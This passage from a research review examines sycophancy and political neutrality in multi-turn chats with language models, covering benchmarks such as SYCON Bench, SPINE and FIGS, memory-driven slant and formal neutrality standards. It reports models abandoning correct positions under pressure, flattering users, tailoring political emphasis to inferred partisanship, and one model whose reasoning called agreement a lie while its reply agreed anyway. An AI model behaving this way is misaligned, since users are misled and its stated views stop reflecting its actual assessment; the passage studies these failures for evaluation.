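Models also gave way to the undecided user. Under direct questioning, they had taken a position by the fourth turn in 96% of these conversations, although the user had only repeated the request for a verdict and offered no argument for either side. This is also capitulation on a question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, which evidence can't settle.

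Models were persuaded more often when they started out neutral than when they started with a position. Nogueira and colleagues picked 55 cases in which a model had stayed neutral in a debate with an undecided user, then had three models argue each side. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded the neutral model in 83.6% of conversations and Sabiazinho-4, a much weaker model, did so in 77.3%, so the arguer's skill made little difference. When the model started with a position and the user argued against it, Opus 4.6 succeeded 71.0% of the time and Sabiazinho-4 58.6%.

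This fits the formula by Shapira and colleagues, in which the same pull towards agreement moves an undecided model much further than a confident one. It also suggests that models that aim to be neutral have a particular weakness, because a model with no view will drift towards whoever is talking. A neutral model can still have a position to defend if it has a definite view about where the evidence stops, for instance that studies of rent control show who gains and who loses but not whose interests should count for more. The experiment didn't distinguish these two kinds of neutral model, so it is still unknown whether the second would resist pressure better.

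### Conceding a point and endorsing a conclusion

Some of what was counted as sycophancy in the debate version may be ordinary fairness to a good argument. The user never asked for an opinion, so the judge had few explicit opinions to assess. It was told to look at how the model behaved, including whether it conceded the user's arguments, and it could count a reply as agreement even if the reply endorsed the claim only implicitly.

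After history D, a model might concede at least three things. It could accept a fact ("Yes, upkeep usually suffers"), accept that the fact matters ("That's a strong argument against rent control"), or accept the conclusion ("So your city shouldn't do it"). The first is correct, and the second is reasonable as long as the model would say the same about strong arguments on the other side. Only the third takes the user's side on the whole question.

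If a judge treated all three as agreement, it would label a model sycophantic for telling an opponent of rent control "Yes, upkeep usually suffers" and a supporter "Yes, rents in controlled homes usually fall". Both statements are accurate and compatible, so the test would penalise the model for admitting that each side has a point.

The published examples include both kinds of concession. In a debate on abortion, Claude Opus 4.6 first conceded a fact, accepting that public health data supported one of the user's claims about criminalisation. By the fourth turn, it said it would "stop playing devil's advocate" because it would be dishonest to pretend otherwise. This went well beyond conceding a single fact, and a reader would take it as an endorsement.

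The judges disagreed about which replies were neutral. When four models judged the same 300 conversations, Grok 4.2 called 21% of the final replies neutral, while the other three did so for 10% to 13%. All four gave the same verdict in 70.3% of cases. A judge with a stricter standard for agreement would therefore have found less sycophancy in debate, perhaps much less for models that concede points readily. Direct questioning is less affected because the user demands an opinion and the model usually gives one. The median of 50.0% for direct questioning is therefore more reliable than the 78.9% for debate, and the gap between them is the least certain part of the result.

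For each reply, a better judge would separately assess which of the user's points the model accepted and what a reader would think the model had concluded. The model could then accept different points from opposing users without this counting against it.

### Pressure that contains no reasons

It is easier to judge whether a change of stance is justified when the user gives the model no reason to change. Hong and colleagues created this situation in debates on 100 topics, which form one part of a test called SYCON Bench. The model defends an assigned position while a scripted user disagrees by sending the same message four times. Almost any change of stance that follows is unwarranted, because the message contains nothing about the topic and repeating it adds nothing.

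The researchers measure two things over five replies. Turn of Flip is the number of replies in which the model holds its position before first leaving it. Number of Flip is the number of times the model moves away from its original position or back to it. If a model holds its position for three replies, turns neutral in the fourth and returns in the fifth, its Turn of Flip is 3 and its Number of Flip is 2.

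OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, had the best scores in the debates. Its Turn of Flip averaged 4.97 and its Number of Flip 0.01, so it rarely changed its position. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 0.83 and 2.63, so it often abandoned its position at once and then went back and forth. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 4.90 and 0.02. When the researchers told the 7B model to reason as a person named Andrew, its Turn of Flip rose from 0.83 to 4.02. They borrowed the idea from research on people who gain distance from a problem by talking about themselves in the third person.

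These scores measure how well a model keeps to an assigned position. In the example above, the model that turned neutral in its fourth reply was penalised, which makes sense in a debate but would be odd in a test of neutrality. The user also asked the model to share its thoughts, which a model could take as permission to drop the role.

In SPINE, a test by Tang and colleagues, a mistaken user argues against the model's correct position. The user is not allowed to concede and must bring a new argument each time, either using one of 23 kinds of fallacy or simply contradicting the model. A second set of conversations uses stereotypes about groups of people instead of factual mistakes.

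In SPINE, a judge scores each reply from 0 (collapse) to 4 (firmly holding the correct position). A reply counts as collapse only if the model states the false claim as generally true in its own voice. Granting part of the user's point lowers the score but does not count as collapse, so SPINE largely avoids the difficulty with concessions.

| Model | False premise, by turn 5 | False premise, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
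|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

These are collapse rates, and the ones for false premises include a few questions that the model got wrong from the start. A five-turn test would have missed a large share of the failures, and a test with scripted user messages would also have missed some. Within five turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of false premises when the user sent the fixed messages from SYCON Bench, and on 50% when the simulated user adapted to its replies.

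Models gave way more often on uncontroversial questions, such as how a traffic light works, than on questions about prejudice. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because training penalises them for endorsing stereotypes, while no similar training teaches them to stick to a fact when someone keeps disagreeing. If that is right, a model's firmness on one kind of question is weak evidence of its firmness on another.

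To tell whether models had been persuaded or had merely given in, the researchers examined the four models in the study whose reasoning they could read. They checked whether the reasoning still contained the correct position when the reply abandoned it. For false premises, it did in 83% of the checkable cases for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In a conversation about how traffic lights detect cars, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the claim, but the reply contained no correction. The plan suggests that the model had not been persuaded.

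Hong and colleagues found something similar when they asked models directly about false premises the models had failed to point out. Each model correctly called between 51% and 75% of them false. Together, the two findings make lack of knowledge an unlikely explanation for most of the failures, although a model that mentions the right answer in its reasoning may not act on it.

The results for each tactic also suggest that the model was responding to pressure rather than evidence. Its position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals, 20.0% of appeals to logic and 21.6% of plain contradictions. A user's distress has no bearing on how traffic lights work, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and it should have had the least effect. These figures don't prove that emotion caused the difference, because the simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation and may have used emotional appeals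 more often when the model's position was already weakening.

### When a flip is the right answer

A test that only counts how often a model changes its stance doesn't distinguish stubbornness from good judgement. In SPINE the user is always wrong, and in the debates of SYCON Bench the user never gives a reason. A program that answered every objection by repeating its first reply would therefore get a nearly perfect score on both, as long as that reply was right, but it would be useless to someone who had just found the draft law.

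*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that can distinguish changing a stance for good reasons from giving way to pressure. It uses a distinction psychologists made in the 1950s between two reasons for agreeing with other people. Under normative influence, people conform to be accepted. Under informational influence, they treat what others say as evidence. Separate rules in FIGS require a model to resist normative influence and to accept informational influence.

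In the running example, a team lead believes that a colleague's missed deadline was deliberate. At first the model should say that a missed deadline doesn't show intent, and it should keep saying so if the team lead replies only "I need you to take my side". If the team lead then shares a verified message in which the colleague admits to holding back work to make the team late, the model should change its stance. Refusing would break the second rule.

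The researchers tested how a count of flips handles justified changes of stance. They ran 55 scenarios in which the user presents valid new evidence partway through, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the assistant, and scored the conversations twice, once with SYCON Bench's method and once with their own judge.

| | FIGS judge: acceptable | FIGS judge: sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| SYCON method: at least one flip | 14 | 11 |
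| SYCON method: no flip | 21 | 9 |

The SYCON method found flips in 25 conversations, and 14 of those were correct updates. In the other 11, the problem was not the flip but something else the model had done, such as flattering the user. The method also missed nine conversations in which the model steadily accommodated the user without changing sides. As a detector of sycophancy, it was wrong in 23 of 55 cases.

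SPINE's rule for collapse can miss the same kind of steady accommodation. In one conversation about a stereotype, the model advised a traveller to act as if everyone in a certain country were out to get them. The reply didn't count as a collapse because it didn't state the stereotype as fact, although a separate SPINE measure recorded it as discriminatory advice.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to SYCON Bench, as Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge. They applied its method to conversations it wasn't designed for, and they used the model's own first answer in place of an assigned position. In the original debates the user offers no reasons, so a change of stance there is nearly always a fault. The criticism applies more strongly to tests in which the user argues with real evidence. These include the debates run by Nogueira and colleagues, although they partly guard against the problem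 by comparing users who take opposing sides.

The same problem turned up in SycEval, an older test that challenges models' answers to mathematical and medical questions and counts any change from right to wrong or wrong to right as sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues reran 400 of its questions, and SycEval flagged 40 of the answers as sycophantic. Their own judge decided that 20 of those were not. The researchers read these 20 and found that the model had corrected a mistake in nine and had kept its correct answer in the other 11.

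A verdict is also a crude measure of belief. A model that gives a claim a 49% chance of being true may reasonably move to 51% after hearing weak evidence for it. A test that forces a choice between "yes" and "no" would record a reversal, even though a good answer in ordinary prose would barely change. On close questions, researchers learn more from the size of the change than from its direction.

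### Can a model resist pressure and still learn?

The main results of FIGS give some grounds for optimism that training models to stand firm won't make them stop listening. Pulipaka and colleagues ran eight models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, through 390 scenarios about sycophancy, each with five messages from the user. With an ordinary system prompt, failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models gave in to pressure in 33% of scenarios on average, but they never failed to update when the evidence called for it.

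When a second system prompt told the models to prioritise accuracy, the share of scenarios in which they gave in to pressure fell to 5%, and they still never refused a justified update. This shows that models can give in much less often without becoming stubborn. But the new evidence in these scenarios may have been too obvious to miss, so the result doesn't show that models would recognise a subtler reason.

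But the models also became less considerate. FIGS separately measures whether a reply acknowledges what the user has said about their feelings and circumstances, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on those scenarios rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A third prompt, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, reduced Gemini's sycophancy from 64.4% to 24.9% without making it any colder, though the researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules.

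A model can therefore respond kindly to a user without changing its factual claims. If the user in history D added that their elderly father lets out one flat and can't afford to repair it, the model should acknowledge this and could explain how a cap might affect small landlords. The father's situation is a real example of a known problem, but it isn't a reason to think the problem is more common than studies have found.

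Suppose the same user then pastes in the draft law, and it covers new buildings. This is new evidence about this particular cap, and the model should acknowledge it: "Your city's draft applies to new flats as well, so I now think it's more likely to reduce building than I did before." If the user replies, "So you agree it's theft," that adds no new evidence. The model can keep its revised view about building and still leave the moral question to the user.

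## Shifts caused by reading, tone and memory of the user

A model's stance can shift even when the user isn't arguing for a side. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a landlords' association's 40-page report on rent control, then asks, "So is it worth doing?" The user hasn't taken a side and may be about to upload a tenants' union report. But the model's context now contains 40 pages of the landlords' case and nothing comparable from tenants.

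### Reading one side's texts

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether the text in a model's context changes its answers. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with text, and then asked the question again. In the reading task, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing from either conservative or progressive sources. The questions were 51 survey items on subjects such as gun control and single-use plastics, and the model had to support or oppose each proposal. In the research task, the model searched the web for its own material.

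For comparison, the researchers ran two tasks in which a second model tried to change the first one's position, either in a debate or through ten rounds of persuasion. Each cell of the table gives the share of stated answers that changed, followed by the share of actions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
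| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |

Reading and research changed fewer of GPT-5's stated answers than debate and persuasion did, but the debate and persuasion tests used different questions, which were moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests. Part of the 72.7% change in GPT-5's answers in those tests therefore reflects a change in which requests it would accept. The 72.7% is also the result for presenting information, the technique that worked best on GPT-5. The other four techniques changed between 60.8% and 65.7% of its answers.

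The table counts every changed answer, in either direction. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% of its answers after reading, but its overall balance moved only 4.5 percentage points to the right after conservative texts and 4.5 points to the left after progressive ones. So about 11 in every 100 answers moved towards the politics of the text and about 7 moved away. Some of these changes were probably on close calls that the model would have answered differently the second time even without reading anything.

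A text can contain evidence, so a shift after reading may be justified. Geng and colleagues examined this by replacing the sentences closest in meaning to each question with a placeholder. If those sentences had caused the shift, removing them should have reduced it, but removal had no consistent effect. In this smaller test, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts with the 200 most relevant sentences removed.

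The researchers conclude that a text's general framing shifts a model more than its specific information on the topic. If so, much of the shift is unwarranted, since the outlook of a book on conservative thought is not evidence about single-use plastics. However, they acknowledge that their method may have missed relevant passages. For example, an argument about liberty can bear on gun control without mentioning guns.

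Shorter texts can also affect a model's answers. Nguyen, Dutta and colleagues found that giving models articles from left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets significantly changed what the models wrote about immigration and crime reduction.

Research changed fewer stated answers than reading did, perhaps because the research agent tended to collect short excerpts and write summaries, partly for copyright reasons, which left less of any one author's prose in its context. In the reading task, shifts from conservative texts generally grew as the researchers raised the length from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while shifts from progressive texts appeared at shorter lengths or not at all.

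Suppose the landlords' report counts the building projects that developers have cancelled since the city announced its cap. The model should use that figure and say that it comes from an interested party. A matched history would contain the tenants' union report instead, perhaps with a count of recent evictions. The two answers could fairly cite different local figures, but they should agree on what the wider research shows, and neither should treat one group's interests as more important because the model has just read 40 pages about them.

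### When answers and actions diverge

To measure actions, Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks in which each available tool or option implied a stance, as choosing a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. Another model judged which position each choice reflected. Stated answers and actions often changed by different amounts, and neither was consistently more stable. Under persuasion, GPT-5 changed far more of its answers than its actions. After research, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 9.5% of its answers but 23.6% of its actions.

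Actions are harder to interpret than stated views, because a model may choose a tool for reasons that have nothing to do with politics. But they still matter for neutrality, since people often ask a model to do something rather than give its opinion. After reading the landlords' report, a model might describe the case for and against rent control exactly as before. If the user then asked it to gather sources for a briefing, it might search mainly for data on construction. A test that measured only the model's stated views would miss this change in its searches.

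### Models in conversation with each other

A model's own earlier replies can also affect its stance, even without a user. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. In one version, two copies of the same model talked with no assigned sides. After every turn, each copy filled in a questionnaire that placed its stance on a scale from 1 to 5.

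The models settled at different levels. Grok 4.1 stayed on the supportive side, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below the midpoint of 3. Their positions did not become increasingly extreme. These scores are averages over many topics, so they don't show that one model is further to the left than another. A model that tends to favour any proposal would look supportive whichever side made it.

The researchers also paired different models and told one to support the proposal and the other to oppose it. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral from either side, although a GPT model told to oppose the proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok remained strongly supportive throughout.

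To measure how much each model influenced its partner, Ko and Geiping converted every reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. They then placed each model's last reply on a scale from 0, where the model ends up when talking to a copy of itself, to 1, where its partner ends up when talking to a copy of itself. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Much of the influence was on manner rather than opinion. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same.

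These results complicate the study of stance drift, meaning any change of stance over a conversation. If a model moves towards the user's view over 20 turns, the user may have influenced it, or the model may have been moving towards the stance it usually settles on, which happened to lie in the same direction.

### A friendly tone

Warmth in a conversation could make a model more agreeable even if the user presents no argument. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested a small Meta model, Llama 3 8B, on 25 topics. For each topic, Buchan told the model in separate trials that the user held one view or its opposite. Buchan's prompt described the model as a friend in a casual conversation, and the model had to answer yes or no to whether it agreed.

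On seven topics, the model agreed with both of the opposing views more than 60% of the time, and its average agreement on those topics was 93%. Agreement fell to 5% when Buchan used a neutral prompt and to 2% when the prompt described the model as an expert.

This is weak evidence that tone has a huge effect on contested questions, because the seven topics were mostly matters of taste. Five were choices such as cats or dogs and tea or coffee, and the other two concerned classical music and sugar. The figure for the casual prompt was also bound to be high, because Buchan selected topics on which the model had agreed with both sides under that prompt.

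The prompts differed in more than tone. The casual one included the instruction "Share your genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis", which would make most models less balanced whatever the tone. It also introduced each view with "I think", while the neutral prompt simply stated the view. A better test of tone would keep the question identical and add only a friendly exchange about the user's weekend.

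The casual prompt had little effect on the model's accuracy on settled facts. The model agreed with false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time.

The words "I think" may have contributed to the difference. *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) identified features inside small models that respond differently to "I think the answer is A" and "My friend thinks the answer is A". The researchers then strengthened these features during debates from SYCON Bench, in which a scripted user keeps disagreeing. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, normally held its position for an average of 3.18 replies. Strengthening the feature linked to the user's own opinion reduced the average to 2.62, while strengthening the one linked to somebody else's opinion raised it to 3.95.

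Sun and colleagues also trained a model to talk to someone called "John" instead of "user". It was about as sycophantic towards people whose names weren't in that training as it was towards John. At least in small models, some deference seems to go to anyone the model is talking to, even without information about that person. Having more information could add to the effect.

### What the system knows about the user

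Jain and colleagues measured this with the conversations of 38 students at American colleges, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks. The researchers gave five models either a student's full conversations or a short memory profile based on them, then asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. They adapted the conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

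| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

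For three of the models, a profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from, though it contained no extra information about the student. Jain and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the instruction to personalise the reply, which accompanied the profile. If they are right, a company could reduce the problem by changing that instruction, without removing anything from the model's memory.

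Conversations generated by ChatGPT on unrelated subjects, which contained nothing about the user, also raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results for GPT 5.1 show that a model can use a memory profile without becoming more agreeable. However, the researchers built the profiles with a simple method from earlier research, and commercial memory systems may behave differently.

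They also tested political explanations. This test used only two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, and gave them full conversations instead of profiles. The models had to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten issues, such as immigration or taxes. The students compared explanations written with and without their conversations, and rated on a four-point scale how close each was to their own views.

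Having the conversations made no significant difference overall, but it mattered when the model could infer the student's politics. When a student said the model had described their views very accurately, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to those views than when it couldn't infer any.

The model has to choose when a prompt asks for only one policy, and it may still accurately explain a policy that suits the student's politics. But the students hadn't asked for a policy they would like. A conservative and a liberal who sent the same message could form different ideas of what the government might do about immigration, and neither would know the other had received a different answer.

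### ChatGPT before the midterms

In the last days before the US midterm elections, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy tested ChatGPT's memory with 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). A browser extension sent the same political questions from each participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The participants told the researchers their party and voting intentions, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT.

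Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were not told whether memory had been on. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even without memory, and the repeated questions showed by how much. The ratings of an answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than the ratings of two answers without memory, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

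With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's side by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation. CITP found no substantial differences in tone or sources and concluded that the slant came from what the answers emphasised. In a short item for Nieman Lab, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, Tameez (2026) quotes CITP's finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

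The study compares answers to the same person from the same account, which gives good reason to think that memory caused the shift. Any constant bias the judges have towards one party should mostly cancel out in the comparison. However, CITP calls the analysis preliminary and is working on a fuller report that may change the numbers.

An average this small would be reassuring only if every answer moved too little to notice. The same average could also result if one answer in 12 moved by a full point, or one in 25 moved by two points, and the rest stayed where they were.

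The average also combines people whose memory reveals their politics with people whose memory contains little except recipes and code. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that the effect should be concentrated in the first group. If memory revealed the politics of half the participants and made no difference for the rest, the shift for the first half would be 0.20 standard deviations, twice the average. The shifts for Democrats and Republicans also go in opposite directions, so if they are equally large, the gap between the two groups' answers grows by twice the shift for either group.

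Memory may also be only part of what personalises an answer. According to CITP, models often have access to a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off, so the comparison doesn't measure any slant from those details. It also doesn't measure any change in the answers as the conversation continues.

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) studied longer conversations and found shifts that look much larger. The researchers had language models play users with various political outlooks, who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, most strongly when the simulated user was extreme. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

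The two results are compatible because Bisbee and colleagues report how often a chatbot moved, whereas CITP reports how far it moved on average, and a small movement can happen often. A simulated user who talks about immigration for several turns also reveals much more about their politics than most people's stored memories do. CITP's figure is the better guide to what an ordinary ChatGPT user gets when asking a single question about an election. But McQue's (2026) report for NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, describes chatbots recommending candidates, so the low rate of recommendations CITP found may not apply to other chatbots or other questions.

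### Telling tailoring from slant

CITP's audit can't show how much of the shift was unjustified. The judges rated which side an answer favoured, but an answer can favour one side because the model has correctly worked out what the user needs to know.

Writing the question out in full, as with history B, also helps to separate useful tailoring from slant if the remembered fact is included. "I rent a flat in Columbus. Would a rent cap help me?" makes sense, because the answer depends on where the user lives and whether they rent. "I'm a Democrat. How have the tariffs affected the country?" is odd, because tariffs have the same effects whoever is asking. A fact that would be irrelevant in the question shouldn't change the substance of the answer when it comes from memory.

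The same fact can have both fair and unfair uses.

| What the model remembers | Useful tailoring | Slant |
|---|---|---|
| The user lives in Ohio | Covers the Ohio Senate race | Assumes the user agrees with most Ohio voters |
| The user is new to economics | Explains "tariff" in plain words | Leaves out findings that complicate the story |
| The user cares most about the cost of living | Begins with the candidates' plans for prices | Assumes that one party's plans will work |
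| The user usually votes Democratic | Explains which primary the user can vote in | Plays up the Democratic candidate's strengths |

The third row is the hardest to apply. One question that CITP's political scientists prepared began, "I care most about my cost of living," and asked whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race. Suppose a voter asks this and the candidates are Hale, who wants to cut tariffs, and Brandt, who wants to cut fuel taxes. The voter's priority makes these plans more relevant than the candidates' views on foreign policy, so a model that begins with the plans is answering the question.

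Both candidates promise lower prices, so the voter's priority doesn't settle which plan is better, and the model has to compare the plans using the evidence. If the evidence shows that one would do more for household budgets, the model should report that, even though it helps one candidate. It still shouldn't conclude "Vote for Hale", because the voter said that the cost of living matters most and may also care about other issues.

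Suppose two voters send this message, and memory shows that one is a Democrat and the other a Republican. Their answers should be the same in substance, because neither mentioned party and a voter's party doesn't affect what fuel costs. If the model tells each voter that their own party's plan is promising and the other is risky, it is telling them what they want to hear while appearing to address their priority.

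The model's memory of a third voter includes a 90-minute drive to work. The model can reasonably begin with fuel prices, because they are a large part of this voter's cost of living. That might make Brandt look better, and a judge rating the answer for slant would probably record a shift towards Brandt's party. The shift would be justified as long as the model began with fuel for every long-distance commuter, whatever their politics.

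Some priorities are associated with a party. An answer for a voter who cares most about climate change will focus on climate policy, and may look favourable to Democrats. If the voter stated that priority, the emphasis follows from the question. The emphasis is harder to defend if the model inferred the priority from the voter's party, because the voter never asked for the narrower answer. People with different standards of neutrality will also disagree about whether emphasis alone can be bias.

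A user may state a priority, such as "I care most about prices", or a belief, such as "I think tariffs lower prices". A priority can change which facts the model presents first, but neither statement should change its account of what tariffs do.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses this distinction in a mathematical model of an AI adviser. The adviser has more information than the user, and its objective includes accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to be true. Users who understand this can discount the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less than they would from an accurate adviser because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who underestimate the incentive wrongly treat the tilt as information.

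In Egorov and Sonin's analysis, the distortion matters most when a person's political preferences and prior beliefs conflict. For example, a voter might like Hale but suspect that Hale's plan would raise prices. An accurate answer could resolve that doubt, but an adviser who wanted to please the voter would explain it away.

The analysis also suggests an experiment in which researchers vary a user's stated preferences and beliefs separately, then use the resulting changes in advice to estimate how much the adviser responds to the facts. They can do this even when they can't change the facts, such as the real effects of a tariff.

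Users usually remember what they wrote earlier in the same chat and expect the model to use it. But they may have forgotten a detail that the system stored in memory months ago, or not know that the model is using it. They then can't tell that the answer depends on that detail, and can't object if it is out of date.

Jain and colleagues propose that chatbots show which remembered details they used for each response. A model can also do this in its answer: "I've started with fuel prices because you've mentioned a long drive to work." A voter who now works from home can then correct the outdated detail in one line.

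## Rival standards for neutrality across a conversation

People who agree that a model shouldn't flatter its users can still disagree about how much an answer may depend on the earlier conversation. There are at least five standards for this, and they can lead to opposite judgements of the same transcript.

| Standard | Rule |
|---|---|
| Same answer | The same words get the same answer, whatever came before |
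| Symmetry | Swapping the sides in the history swaps the sides in the answer |
| Running balance | Later turns supply what earlier turns left out |
| Fixed verdict | History may affect topic, detail and vocabulary, but not the verdict or the weight of the evidence |
| Equal approval | People on each side would accept the answer at the same rate |

### The same answer to the same words

The case for this standard assumes that the words of a question determine what it asks, and that a fair answerer treats everyone who asks it alike. Both assumptions look right in an example from *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), by Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which language models gave different answers in Armenian and in Azerbaijani when asked which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. The choice of language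 has no bearing on whose territory it is, so such a difference is a fault, and two users can discover it by comparing answers.

As Stray points out, this standard does not specify which answer everyone should get. A model that repeated one government's position to every user would meet it.

The assumption about words fails more often. After history B, "So is it worth doing?" is mainly about tenants like the neighbour, and after history C it is about the shortage of homes, so one answer can't serve both users. The standard could instead require the same answer whenever the question, written out in full, is the same. That rule is better but harder to apply, because people can disagree about how to write the question out. Even under that rule, a model that repeated its old answer after a user pasted in the draft law would be ignoring new evidence.

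### Symmetry and the flatterer

Symmetry allows answers to differ as long as they differ in the same way for both sides. It assumes that the model has no reason to prefer either side, so that two mirrored conversations differ only in who is on which side. Let h be the history, q the question, f the model's answer and s the operation that swaps the sides. The standard is then

f(s(h), s(q)) = s(f(h, q))

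In words, swapping the sides before the model answers should give the same result as swapping them in its answer afterwards. If h is history D, with its three arguments against rent control, then s(h) contains three comparable arguments in favour. The question "So is it worth doing?" doesn't favour a side, so the swap leaves it unchanged. "Why is rent control a bad idea?" becomes "Why is rent control a good idea?"

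This works well for requests for help, such as writing leaflets for and against rent control, because anyone can compare how lively the leaflets are without knowing whether rent control is a good policy.

A model that agrees with every user satisfies the formula. After history D it answers that the city should reject rent control, and after the mirror image of D it answers that the city should adopt it, so swapping the sides in the history swaps the sides in the answer. A model that disagrees with every user also satisfies the formula. Real models often come close to agreeing with every user. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, the median model agreed with both of two opposing users on half the topics, even when the users only asked for its opinion.

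A little algebra shows what symmetry misses. Score each answer from −1 (firmly against rent control) to +1 (firmly in favour), and keep the question the same, so that f(h) is the score after history h. Two quantities then describe how the model handles a pair of mirrored histories:

lean = (f(h) + f(s(h))) ÷ 2

pull = (f(h) − f(s(h))) ÷ 2

The lean is the model's average position, and the size of the pull is how far the user's side moves the model from that average. For example, a model that scores −0.8 after history D and +0.4 after its mirror image has a lean of −0.2 and a pull of size 0.6.

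Symmetry requires a lean of zero but allows any pull, so the flatterer meets it with a lean of 0 and a pull of 1, the largest possible. The same-answer standard instead requires a pull of zero and allows any lean. A model that met both standards would have to score exactly 0 after every history, so combining them to catch every fault would require a model that never takes a position on anything.

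That is a reasonable result for the morality of abortion but a bad one for climate change. Suppose a user starts a new chat and asks, "Is climate change real or a hoax?" The empty history and the question are each their own mirror image, so the formula requires the answer to be its own mirror image too, which means a score of 0. A model that correctly says climate change is real therefore fails.

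Swapping the evidence along with the sides would fix this. An honest model would call climate change a hoax if the evidence pointed that way, so it passes the revised test. Researchers can't reverse the real climate evidence, but they can invent a policy dispute and write both versions of the evidence. The flatterer still passes because it ignores the evidence in both versions. The revised formula therefore still needs a separate limit on the pull.

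### Balance over the whole conversation

Someone who reads an entire conversation doesn't need both sides in every reply. If a model has explained the harms of rent control at length, it can cover the benefits next. Running balance therefore applies to the conversation as a whole and depends on the user reading all of it.

American broadcasting had a roughly similar rule, the Fairness Doctrine. *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall's essay about research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, recounts its history. From 1949, the doctrine required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. The duty fell on the station, so a later programme could supply what an earlier one had left out. Critics said that networks avoided contentious subjects for fear of having to give everyone time, and the Federal Communications Commission repealed the doctrine in 1987.

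A model under the same rule would have a similar reason to avoid one-sided requests, because each leaflet it wrote would oblige it to present the other side. It is also hard to measure how much the model should then add. Counting the findings the user hasn't seen makes more sense than matching length, since nobody who has received 2,400 words against rent control wants another 2,400 in favour added to the next reply. A user who has read only about construction and repairs mainly needs to hear that rents usually fall in controlled homes and that tenants there tend to stay put, which takes two sentences.

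The standard fails when the user leaves early. Someone who reads three replies about the harms and then closes the chat never sees the benefits, and the model can't predict which reply will be the last. It may also lose access to its earlier replies. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, ChatGPT can drop parts of a very long conversation, and the user may not realise which parts are still available to the model.

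Running balance can also lead a model that has been too harsh on rent control for three turns to be too generous for the next three, which improves the average but misleads the user a second time. The model should correct its earlier replies instead. The standard is most useful as a reminder to check whether the user is about to act on only one side of the evidence.

### A fixed verdict

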